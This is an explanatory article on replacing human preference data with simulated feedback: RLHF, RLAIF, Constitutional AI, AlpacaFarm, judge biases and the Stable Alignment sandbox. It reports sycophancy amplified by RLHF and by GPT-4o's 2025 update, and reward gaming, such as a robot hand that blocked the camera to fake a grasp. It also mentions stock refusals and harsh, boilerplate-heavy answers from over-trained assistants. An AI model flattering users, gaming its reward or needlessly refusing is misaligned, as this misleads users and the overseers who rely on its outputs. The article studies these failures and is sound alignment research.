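# Simulated feedback in place of human preference data for aligning language models

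## Training on human preferences and where it falls short

Simulated feedback means using other language models in place of the people whose judgements normally guide a language model's training. It is used after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. A pretrained model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be helpful or truthful. Developers then show people the model's answers, ask which ones they like better, and adjust the model to produce more answers that those people would probably prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and by 2023 it was the central method for turning a pretrained language model into an assistant.

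Human judgement is expensive and carries the mistakes and blind spots of the people who supply it, so researchers have begun to simulate parts of the feedback process. Because each kind of simulation addresses a particular weakness in the human process, this section describes the human process first.

### One prompt through the pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the version of RLHF that much later work builds on. The OpenAI team started from GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then compared the model's answers instead of writing their own.

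Suppose a user says his sister is furious because he missed her engagement party for work. He thinks she is overreacting and asks whether he should wait for her to apologise. The model produces two answers. Answer A agrees that she is being unreasonable and tells him to wait. Answer B suggests that she has a fair grievance and that he should call her. A rater reads both and picks A. That choice, stored with the prompt and the two answers, is one item of preference data. To get more comparisons from each prompt, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. They did this for about 33,000 prompts.

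The next step is to train a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects those numbers to the raters' choices. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

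With rewards of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater picks A. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each choice. At a gap of 1, this loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so an unexpected choice changes the reward model much more than an expected one.

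Last comes the optimisation. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model toward whatever scores well. The objective has two parts:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far $\pi$'s probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the ideal solution, which multiplies each answer's probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

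Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the starting model gives A 30% of the time and B 70%. At $\beta = 1$ the trained model gives A 54% of the time. At $\beta = 0.25$ it gives A 96% of the time, although the reward model predicts that more than a quarter of raters would choose B. RLHF shifts the model toward the answer most raters prefer rather than reproducing the spread of opinion among them, and a weaker penalty shifts it further.

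Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the reward model. It starts from the usual objective, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for diverging from the starting model. At the optimum, an answer's reward equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can apply the Bradley–Terry loss directly to the language model's own probabilities, using the same preference data that would otherwise train a reward model.

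### The people who rate ChatGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, but by September 2026 hundreds were working on ChatGPT. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September, describes how they read real ChatGPT conversations on OpenAI's behalf. For each task, a contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several generated answers. Internal documents that Cox saw show the contractors steering ChatGPT away from sycophancy and from describing itself as if it were human. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. One rater in North America earned more than $50 an hour, according to *OpenAI angajează contractori pentru a citi conversațiile reale ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT*, Point.md's Romanian-language summary of the story.

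A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that, according to one internal document, some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. The rules forbid them to use AI. They also forbid the reviewers who check other contractors' work to use it, and the ban extends to Grammarly, translation tools and AI detectors, which the document describes as unreliable. Reviewers look instead for repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast completion. Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about the OpenAI projects said people had lost their places for using AI, and one contractor who admitted using AI shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, a company that supplies many of these workers, said it removes anyone it catches.

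The sources are anonymous and their estimates are loose (one spoke of "tons" of people caught in a group of thousands). We can conclude from them that human ratings are still in heavy use and that machines produce some of the work OpenAI pays for as human, but they are far from enough to estimate what share. A contractor who lets a chatbot pick the better answer has replaced the human rater with a simulated one, but without anyone having chosen the model, written its instructions or compared its choices with those of people.

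### Short-run problems

A short-run problem is a fault in the answer or conversation that the rater is looking at. A long-run problem appears only later, in what happens to the user, in effects on society, or as AI systems become more capable than their overseers and people's values change. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), the best-known list of RLHF's problems, instead divides them into "tractable" problems, which better practice within RLHF could fix, and "fundamental" ones, which call for a different method or for other safeguards around it. The list is now three years old, and better evidence is available on several points.

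Casper and colleagues counted cost as a fundamental problem. A finite budget forces developers to choose between careful ratings and long conversations, and they tend to give up the long conversations. The cost of a single dataset is manageable. At $50 an hour, a ten-minute ranking costs a little over eight dollars, so one ranking for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would cost about $275,000. But developers have to keep buying new ratings, because training changes the model and its answers drift away from those that the reward model learned from. Casper and colleagues expected this pressure to push companies toward free data from their own users, which OpenAI tried in 2025, with results described below.

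Raters make errors partly because they are rushed. The Guardian, quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reported on thousands of contract workers who rate Google's AI products, one of whom had to finish dozens of tasks a day at ten minutes each. Raters also have to guess what the user wanted, because they usually did not write the prompts themselves. And some raters do not try to answer well. A contractor who has worked for several AI companies told Cox that he or she sometimes chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. In 2023, Casper and colleagues could point to malicious raters only as a possibility. The contractor's account is a reported case, but it does not show how much damage such raters do.

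Even diligent raters disagree. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, and Casper and colleagues found rates from 63% to 77% across three projects. If all pairs were equally hard and raters chose independently, 73% agreement would mean that each rater picks the more popular answer about 84% of the time. The usual pipeline treats disagreement as noise, but some of it reflects real differences in what people want. If 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% the other, a reward model that fits this exactly learns a reward gap of 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, a language model that was equally likely to give either answer at first ends up giving the majority's answer 98% of the time. Comparisons also don't record how strongly raters feel, so a slight preference for one answer counts as much as a judgment that the other is dangerous.

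Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Answer A in the example is a mild case. Casper and colleagues knew that RLHF could make it worse but regarded the extent to which RLHF causes it as unclear. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, supply the missing mechanism. Let $p$ be the share of agreeing answers before training, and let $\Delta$ be the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. When the penalty is strong, training changes the share of agreeing answers by approximately

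$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

For the sister prompt, with $p = 0.3$, $\Delta = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, this gives a rise of 21 percentage points, close to the exact figure of 24. The rate of agreement rises when $\Delta$ is positive and falls when it is negative, but it hardly changes if the model almost never agrees to begin with.

In the idealised case where the reward model can fit the raters' choices perfectly, a positive $\Delta$ comes from the raters. Its sign depends on the average log-odds that they prefer the agreeing answer, so a bare majority for agreement is not sufficient to make it positive. For example, if raters favour the agreeing answer 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten and reject it 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average is slightly negative and training reduces sycophancy.

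Shapira and colleagues then measured the tilt in publicly available reward models. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user hints at or insists on a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They also applied a simple form of optimisation pressure, drawing several answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and reduced it on the others. This is a convincing test of the mechanism, but because the 64 responses of each kind were written to order, the 30 to 40% figure describes the reward models and not how often a deployed assistant flatters anyone.

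OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same problem in a live product. An April 2025 update to GPT‑4o made ChatGPT validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness and safety, and for this update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users in small-scale tests liked the model. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, the episode does not isolate the effect of the clicks. It is consistent, however, with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who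 wrote the prompt also rates the answer.

The remaining short-run problem is gaming of the reward model. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of the raters it was trained on 72% of the time and those of other raters 70% of the time. Some of the misses reflect disagreement among people, and others are errors. Optimisation favours the answers that score highest, which will include some that the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation means pushing a measured reward so far that the quality it stands for falls. Casper and colleagues cite a crude form of this from early experiments without a KL penalty, in which the language model drifted into nonsense that scored well. The penalty guards against this by keeping the model's answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable.

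It helps much less when the reward model accurately reflects the raters' judgments but those judgments are wrong. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people watching the video.

Developers can address some of these problems without simulating people. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest deduction from the reward of agreeing answers that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the two-answer example, this deduction equals the reward gap of 1 point, and subtracting it from answer A's reward returns the model to giving that answer 30% of the time. They have not tested the correction in training, and it needs a reliable detector of unwarranted agreement, which the model could learn to exploit too.

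### Long-run problems

Nearly all preference data consist of ratings given at the end of a conversation, before anyone knows its consequences. A rater who compares two answers about a quarrel between a brother and sister, for example, never finds out whether they made up. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this limit early. They had asked raters to mark potentially harmful answers, but stopped because this took too much speculation about how people would use the answers. Raters marked more visible features instead, such as violent content. In 2025, OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the failed update, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But even long-term satisfaction doesn't guarantee that an answer helped, since a user can be content for months with advice that did him no good.

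When a user asks a chatbot about a conflict with a sister, the sister doesn't get to rate the answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied almost exactly this situation in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In the main experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version came away 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. They also rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

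Training a model on those ratings would push it toward causing this harm. The study recorded what people intended just after the chat and did not check whether they later apologised, so the size of the lasting effect is unknown. Whatever its size, the ratings conflict with the absent person's interest. One possible reason for the effect is that the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the absent person or consider their point of view.

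Raters cannot judge some answers even with all the information on the screen, and Casper and colleagues count this among the fundamental problems. In the 2022 evidence they had, people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even with no time limit, and programmers overlooked security holes in code written with an AI assistant's help. Raters who cannot check an answer judge it by how it sounds, so RLHF rewards answers that sound right. These are old measurements on weak models, but the argument gets stronger as models improve, because ordinary raters can verify a smaller share of the answers.

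Finally, preference data can go out of date. Casper and colleagues noted that people's preferences depend on context and change over time, which a fixed reward function cannot capture. A model trained in 2022 on the choices of 40 contractors keeps reflecting those choices until someone collects new ones. The circumstances in which people apply their values can change in months, even if the values themselves take decades to shift. OpenAI said in May 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, so ratings gathered for one pattern of use were shaping its responses in another.

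### What can be simulated

Researchers have tried to replace or supplement five parts of this process with language models. None of these changes is meant to solve over-optimisation, because a model in training can also exploit errors in the reward from a simulated judge.

- A simulated rater compares answers in place of a human annotator. Training on its choices is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and the aim is to cut the cost of ratings and the errors of hurried or indifferent raters.
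- Simulated peers are a community of models that comment on one another's answers and revise them. They address mistakes and flattery that a single judge would let through.
- Simulated consequences come from a world model, a model used to predict what happens after an answer. A rater who has seen the prediction can give hindsight feedback, which addresses premature ratings and, if the prediction takes in other people, harm to those outside the conversation.
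- A simulated user writes the human side of a conversation. This makes it affordable to train on long exchanges and to catch faults, sycophancy included, that build up over many turns.
- A simulated future overseer is either a weak model put in charge of a stronger one or a stand-in for people whose values have moved on. It addresses answers that raters cannot check and preferences that go out of date.

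## Simulated raters: language models in place of annotators

The simplest way to simulate human feedback is to keep the RLHF pipeline unchanged and have a language model supply the labels. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B with the probability that a model does. The result then depends on how closely the model's choices match people's and on how the mismatches affect training.

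In the example of the brother who missed the engagement party, a developer shows a judge model his message and the two answers, and asks which answer is better. The developer can then read the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as its next word. If answer B gets 70% when it comes second and 50% when it comes first, its average is 60%. The reward model trains on that 60/40 split, whereas a human rater's click would have recorded only that the rater preferred B. The steps after labeling are the same as in RLHF.

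The judge's label depends on the standard set in its instruction. If the judge is told to pick the answer the brother would enjoy more, A is a reasonable choice, and if it is told to pick the one that takes his sister's side into account, B is. A developer can change the standard by rewriting a sentence and running the judge again, whereas with human raters they would have to brief the raters again and buy new ratings.

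### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), from Anthropic, was the first serious attempt to replace annotators with a language model. It aimed to train a harmless assistant using a short list of written principles, called a constitution, in place of all human labels about harm.

Bai and colleagues began with a model that RLHF had already made helpful but that had not been trained to avoid harm, and gave it prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one example, a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app for it. When told to identify what was harmful in its answer, the model wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It was then told to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against the idea. The researchers ran this cycle four times per prompt, each time using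 one of 16 principles chosen at random. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when they rewrote the answer without a critique.

In the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model compared them using a randomly chosen principle. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The feedback model's probabilities became the preference labels, and ordinary reward modelling and reinforcement learning followed.

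People still did much of the work. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people supplied about 43% of its labels. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples shown to the models, and more than 42,000 of the harmful prompts. Crowdworkers then judged the finished assistants.

Those crowdworkers rated the new assistant as less harmful than one trained on human harm labels, at a similar level of helpfulness. But Bai and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. The human labels came from an earlier period, when the instructions led workers to reward evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the final test, workers were told to prefer answers that explained their objections. Some of the advantage of AI feedback may therefore come from using up-to-date instructions. The ability to relabel everything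 quickly when instructions change is a real benefit of AI feedback, but the comparison doesn't show that the AI judged harm better than people would have under the same instructions.

The AI labels also had faults. With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added boilerplate reassurance to most of its answers to harmful prompts, telling users that they were valued and cared for. Bai and colleagues reduced this by rewriting principles to discourage overreaction. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the trained assistant's answers became more extreme. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better.

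### AI labels against human labels

Constitutional AI mixed human and AI feedback, so it didn't show how the two compare on the same task. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made that comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained the smallest PaLM 2 model on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. One version learned from existing human preference data, and the other from the largest PaLM 2 model's labels on pairs of answers. Human evaluators then compared both versions with the starting model, which had learned only from example answers.

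| Human evaluation | AI labels | Human labels | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% | – |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% | – |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% | – |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% | – |
| Answers judged harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

When evaluators compared the two models directly, they chose the AI-trained model's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful answers 52% of the time, neither of which differs significantly from a tie. The length correction, which estimates the result if both answers had been equally long, removes more than half of the apparent gain in summarisation for both human and AI labels. Much of what the models learned from either kind of label was therefore to write longer summaries.

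The reward model trained on human labels predicted human choices more accurately than the one trained on AI labels. On choices that neither had been trained on, it was right 79% of the time for summaries, compared with 74%, and 76% of the time for helpful dialogue, compared with 68%. Yet the resulting assistants were equally popular. Many of the extra errors may have been on close pairs, where picking the "wrong" answer does little harm. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to how useful it will be in training.

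They also report that the large judge agreed with human choices on summaries 78% of the time, slightly above the 73–77% agreement between people on that dataset. The comparison favours the judge, because they measured its agreement only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with human choices on 63% of the same pairs. Even so, a summariser trained on the small model's labels beat the starting model 68% of the time.

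Lee and colleagues then tried dropping the reward model. Instead, the judge scores each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of those scores weighted by their probabilities. This avoids having a reward model that goes out of date during training. On summaries, using the small judge directly gave a 74% win rate over the starting model, against 68% when they used the same judge to train a reward model first. On helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting model were the same model, and evaluators still preferred the trained version 66% of the time. So a judge doesn't have to be stronger than the model it trains, at least on short tasks like these, where comparing two answers may be easier than writing a good one.

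Adding AI labels to the human ones did not help. The mixture won 71% of the time and human labels alone won 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI labels seem to have carried much the same information as the human ones, and Lee and colleagues estimated that they cost less than a tenth as much.

### AlpacaFarm: imitating the noise

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead used simulated raters to build a cheap test bed where researchers could compare training methods before paying for human data. For this purpose, simulated raters have to reproduce people's inconsistency as well as their preferences.

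A single GPT-4 prompt matched the majority vote of three human raters roughly 65% of the time, about as often as another human did, but its labels varied far too little. One of its labels differed from the majority of three others it gave in about 10% of cases, compared with 35% for people. Dubois and colleagues therefore built a pool of 13 simulated raters from three OpenAI models, with different prompts and examples, and instructed two of the raters to favour longer or shorter answers. This raised the disagreement rate to 26%. For training data, they also flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which raised it to 43%.

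To see what flipping does, suppose that 90% of raters prefer answer A. After a quarter of the labels flip, the share recorded for A is

$$0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.70$$

The noise reduces the log-odds, which are the reward gap that a well-fitted reward model learns, from 2.20 to 0.85. Most labels still favour A, but 30% now favour the less popular answer, up from 10%. Even if everyone prefers A, the recorded share can't exceed 75%, which caps the gap at 1.10. When labels are limited, this weaker signal leads the reward model to make more mistakes. Optimisation then favours answers that the model mistakenly scores too high.

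In the experiments, models trained with human labels improved for a while and then got worse, even as their measured reward kept rising. The same happened with the noisy simulated labels. With the single GPT-4 rater, the win rate kept rising, which would have led a researcher to train for much too long. Using this rater also made best-of-1,024 sampling, which draws 1,024 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, look far better than reinforcement learning, when human data showed the reverse.

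Dubois and colleagues tested the ingredients separately and found that the over-optimisation came mainly from the flipped labels. The pool of 13 without flips showed no over-optimisation, while a single GPT-4 prompt with flips did. They flipped 25% of labels because that was the lowest rate they tried that produced the effect (17.5% did not). So the simulator reproduces over-optimisation partly because they tuned it to, and we can't treat the 25% as a measure of how often people contradict themselves.

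The test bed served its main purpose well. The ranking of systems trained and judged in simulation had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking of systems trained on human feedback and judged by humans, where 1 means identical order. That figure includes existing models such as GPT-4, which were not trained in the study and are easy to rank. Without them, the correlation is 0.94, which is good but based on only six models, with one neighbouring pair swapped. A thousand simulated training labels cost $6, compared with about $300 for human ones.

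The noise that made the simulator realistic also made it less useful for training. Human evaluators compared several of the trained models with Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time. A model trained on human labels won 55% of these comparisons, one trained on labels from the single GPT-4 rater won 50%, and one trained on labels from the noisy pool won 43%, one point less than before that training. The most consistent judge available is therefore the better choice for improving an assistant, but predicting how a method will behave with real people requires the less consistent one.

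### Biases of AI judges

Random label flips average out as the data grow, but a systematic preference does not. Suppose two answers are equally good and a judge picks the longer one 55% of the time. That implies a reward gap of 0.20, and with $\beta = 0.1$, a language model that started out equally likely to give either answer ends up giving the longer one 88% of the time. A small bias therefore matters much more in a judge that supplies training labels than in one that only grades a finished model.

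Position bias is the easiest bias to measure. When Lee and colleagues (2023) swapped the order of the two answers, their largest judge picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so in 56%. Newer judges have improved unevenly. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed each pair in both orders to 21 models released between 2024 and 2026, and measured how far the share of wins for the first position strayed from one half. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.002 and Qwen 3 8B by 0.192, so Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time. Both Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the next most biased, gave nearly identical verdicts when asked again. Repeating the same verdicts is therefore no evidence that a judge is fair, since a judge that always picks the first answer would repeat them too.

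Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff found in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) that five judges from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, hardly ever change their verdict when the order of the answers is swapped. But a judge with little position bias on one task can evidently have a strong bias on another. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly prefers the second position when it compares summaries. In 794 of the 908 pairs where the order affected its verdict, it chose whichever summary came second. Norman and colleagues had measured a bias of only 0.041 for the same model on a set of general chat questions.

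The evidence on length is more mixed. Across the 21 judges, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011) between the verdict and the difference in length. But length and quality vary together in ordinary answers, so a near-zero correlation can hide a bias that a controlled test would expose. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares such tests and remedies, reports that the direction of the bias depends on the model family. Three judges favoured answers with added filler, a Claude judge leaned towards shorter answers, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Lukassen and colleagues point out that padding can make an answer look thorough or long-winded, and that a judge that marks padding down is wrong only when the padded answer is the better one. They therefore tested padding on either answer. Since both answers in each pair were correct and differed mainly in clarity, marking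 down the better one for its padding is sometimes defensible.

Reward models show a similar reversal, because some developers have overcorrected after years of trying to reduce long-windedness. All the models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) had some length bias, but several newer ones penalised long answers so heavily that they could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

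A preference for familiar style is harder to measure, because a model that rates its own answers highly may simply write good answers. Researchers can separate the two on tasks with a checkable solution by looking for cases where the judge prefers its own answer even though it is wrong. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) sums up work showing that judges also favour text from models in the same family and from models that behave similarly. Some of that work links the preference to familiarity, with judges favouring text they can easily predict. The preference could reinforce itself in training, because a developer that uses one of its own models to judge the next would reward the style its models share, and the next judge would have learned that style too.

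The standard remedies are to swap the order and average, to pool several judges, and to rewrite the judging instruction. Swapping doubles the number of judgments. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) describes a check that takes less computation, in which simple classifiers use a judge's internal activations from one pass to predict whether the verdict would change in the other order. The classifiers beat the alternatives on all four judges tested, though a developer would still need to rerun the pairs they flag. Evidence for other remedies is limited. *Judging the Judges* tested 20 combinations of judge and remedy, and only two gave improvements that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Those improvements were 11.5 and 7.5 percentage points.

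Pooling ratings from several judges cancels the errors that differ between judges but keeps the ones they share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), for example, language models' ratings of other models' behaviour tended to agree with what those models had reported about themselves, while human ratings of the same samples did not. Length, formatting and enthusiasm did not explain the difference. A panel of such judges would agree with one another while erring in the same direction, so a developer needs some human labels to detect the error.

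Cheaper judges may bring back older faults. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text and cost about 37 times less than the 2026 judges. All eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. An assistant trained on those labels could learn to strip feeling out of its answers, a poor habit when advising people about their families.

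### Where people still do the rating

AI feedback began as a source of cheap preference labels but now has other uses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces its spread into evaluation and then into rubric-based rewards, in which a judge model scores an answer against a list of written criteria. These rewards extend reinforcement learning to tasks such as writing essays and giving advice, where no program can check the result.

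Cox's reporting showed that OpenAI and Anthropic still use human raters. OpenAI's ban on contractors using AI suggests that it wants judgments its own models would not supply. The reporting does not make clear what share of either company's preference labels now comes from models. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* that human annotation could not keep up with improving models, but they still considered human oversight necessary to keep automated training within ethical and social limits.

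The case for handing over routine comparisons is strong. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an AI label cost about six cents, including showing the two answers in both orders. At that price, six comparisons for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would cost about $12,000, compared with the $275,000 estimated earlier for human rankings at $50 an hour. AI judges have also become much better at spotting errors. On a benchmark with objectively correct labels, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o, from 2024, picked the right answer 67% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, did so 96% of the time. Simulated raters also don't get tired or click at random to finish a shift. Their judgments can still vary when two answers are close in quality, and *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a roughly 40-fold difference in stability between judges, so developers have to measure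 the consistency of the particular model they use.

A closer match to human raters is not always an improvement, because a simulated rater that copied human taste perfectly would share the preference for sycophantic answers that Cheng and colleagues found. A written principle can tell the judge to value honesty or consider the sister's point of view, which is more than most human raters' clicks convey. But the judge still reads the two answers before the brother has acted on either, so it has to guess whether he will call her and how she will respond.

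## Simulated communities: peer feedback and revised answers

A simulated rater only picks the better of two answers, but people learning how to treat others are told what they did wrong and can try again. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that people acquire norms through interaction, while a language model learns in isolation and ends up giving stock refusals. To supply that interaction, their method, Stable Alignment, has a simulated community discuss and revise answers, then trains a smaller model on the record.

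### The Sandbox

The simulated community runs in a program called Sandbox, on a 10 by 10 grid with one agent in each cell. Each agent is a language model with a memory of the questions it has answered and the feedback it has received. Liu and colleagues ran three of these communities, each on a different OpenAI model (text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4). The agents discussed 9,662 questions from a dataset that Anthropic collected for RLHF. Many of the questions, such as how to steal from a cash register without getting caught, invite a bad answer.

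In the example of the brother and the engagement party, an agent first retrieves its answer to the most similar question in its memory, which keeps its opinions consistent. It then drafts a reply, perhaps that the sister is overreacting and he should wait. Other agents, chosen at random, each rate the draft from 1 to 7 and give a reason, for example that it doesn't address why she is hurt. The first agent revises its answer using these comments and stores the new version. Separate observers, copies of ChatGPT without a memory, rate the draft and the revision for how well they fit shared social values and how engaging they are. The simulation ends when the product of the two average ratings stops rising.

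The rating instruction, rather than discussion among the agents, sets the shared values: an answer should be harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful. The Sandbox is therefore closer to Constitutional AI than its description as a society suggests, since both methods revise answers using criticism based on a written standard. The main difference is that in the Sandbox the criticism comes from other agents. These agents are onlookers, whereas a later method called MATRIX simulates the people an answer affects.

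### Learning from the record

The three societies produced 169,000 training samples, about 17 per question. Liu and colleagues used them to train Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that can follow instructions. The training has three stages:

- In Imitation, the model sees four answers to the same question with different ratings and learns to favour the best.
- In Self-Critic, it sees a question and an answer and learns to write the feedback the agents gave.
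- In Realignment, the prompt contains a question and a poor answer, and the model learns to write the criticism followed by a better answer.

Self-Critic uses ordinary fine-tuning. Imitation and Realignment use a loss that also pushes the model away from badly rated answers:

$$J = J_{\text{best}} + \lambda \sum_{i \neq \text{best}} \max\big(J_{\text{best}} - J_i + (r_{\text{best}} - r_i)\,M,\; 0\big)$$

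$J_{\text{best}}$ and $J_i$ are the usual imitation losses for the best answer and another answer, and a lower loss means that the model assigns the answer a higher probability. The answers' ratings are $r_{\text{best}}$ and $r_i$, and the constant $M$ sets how much lower the best answer's loss must be for each point of difference in rating. Liu and colleagues recommend 0.2 for $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty.

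For example, if $M$ is 0.1 (an illustrative value), the revised answer to the brother might have a rating of 7 and a loss of 1.2, and the draft a rating of 3 and a loss of 1.5. Because the ratings differ by four points, the draft's loss must be at least 0.4 higher than the revision's to avoid a penalty. It is only 0.3 higher, so the penalty is 0.1, which adds 0.02 to the total loss after weighting. If the draft's loss rises to 1.6 while the revision's stays at 1.2, the penalty disappears and training stops making the draft less likely. If the draft had a rating of 6, its loss would need to be only 0.1 higher, so there would be no penalty. The loss therefore accounts for how much better one answer is, which ordinary preference data does not record.

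Unlike this formula, the pseudocode that Liu and colleagues published averages the gaps before cutting them off at zero, so an answer that is already far behind can cancel the penalty for one that is too close.

### What the community contributed

Human annotators rated the finished model's answers from 1 to 10 on 200 questions about helpfulness and harmlessness. They also rated its answers on an adversarial version of the test, which attaches a bad answer to each question to try to make the model produce a similar one.

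| Model | Standard test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, before this training | 5.49 | 2.52 |
| RLHF baseline | 5.69 | 5.22 |
| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 |
| Imitation only | 6.43 | 6.27 |
| Imitation and Self-Critic | 6.56 | 6.59 |
| All three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 |

These are large gains for a small model, but the comparison with RLHF doesn't test whether a simulated community is a better source of feedback than human raters. Liu and colleagues used the Sandbox data for the competing methods too, so the table only compares ways of learning from a simulated community. The RLHF baseline also used TRLX, an open-source implementation that may have been weaker than a developer's own pipeline.

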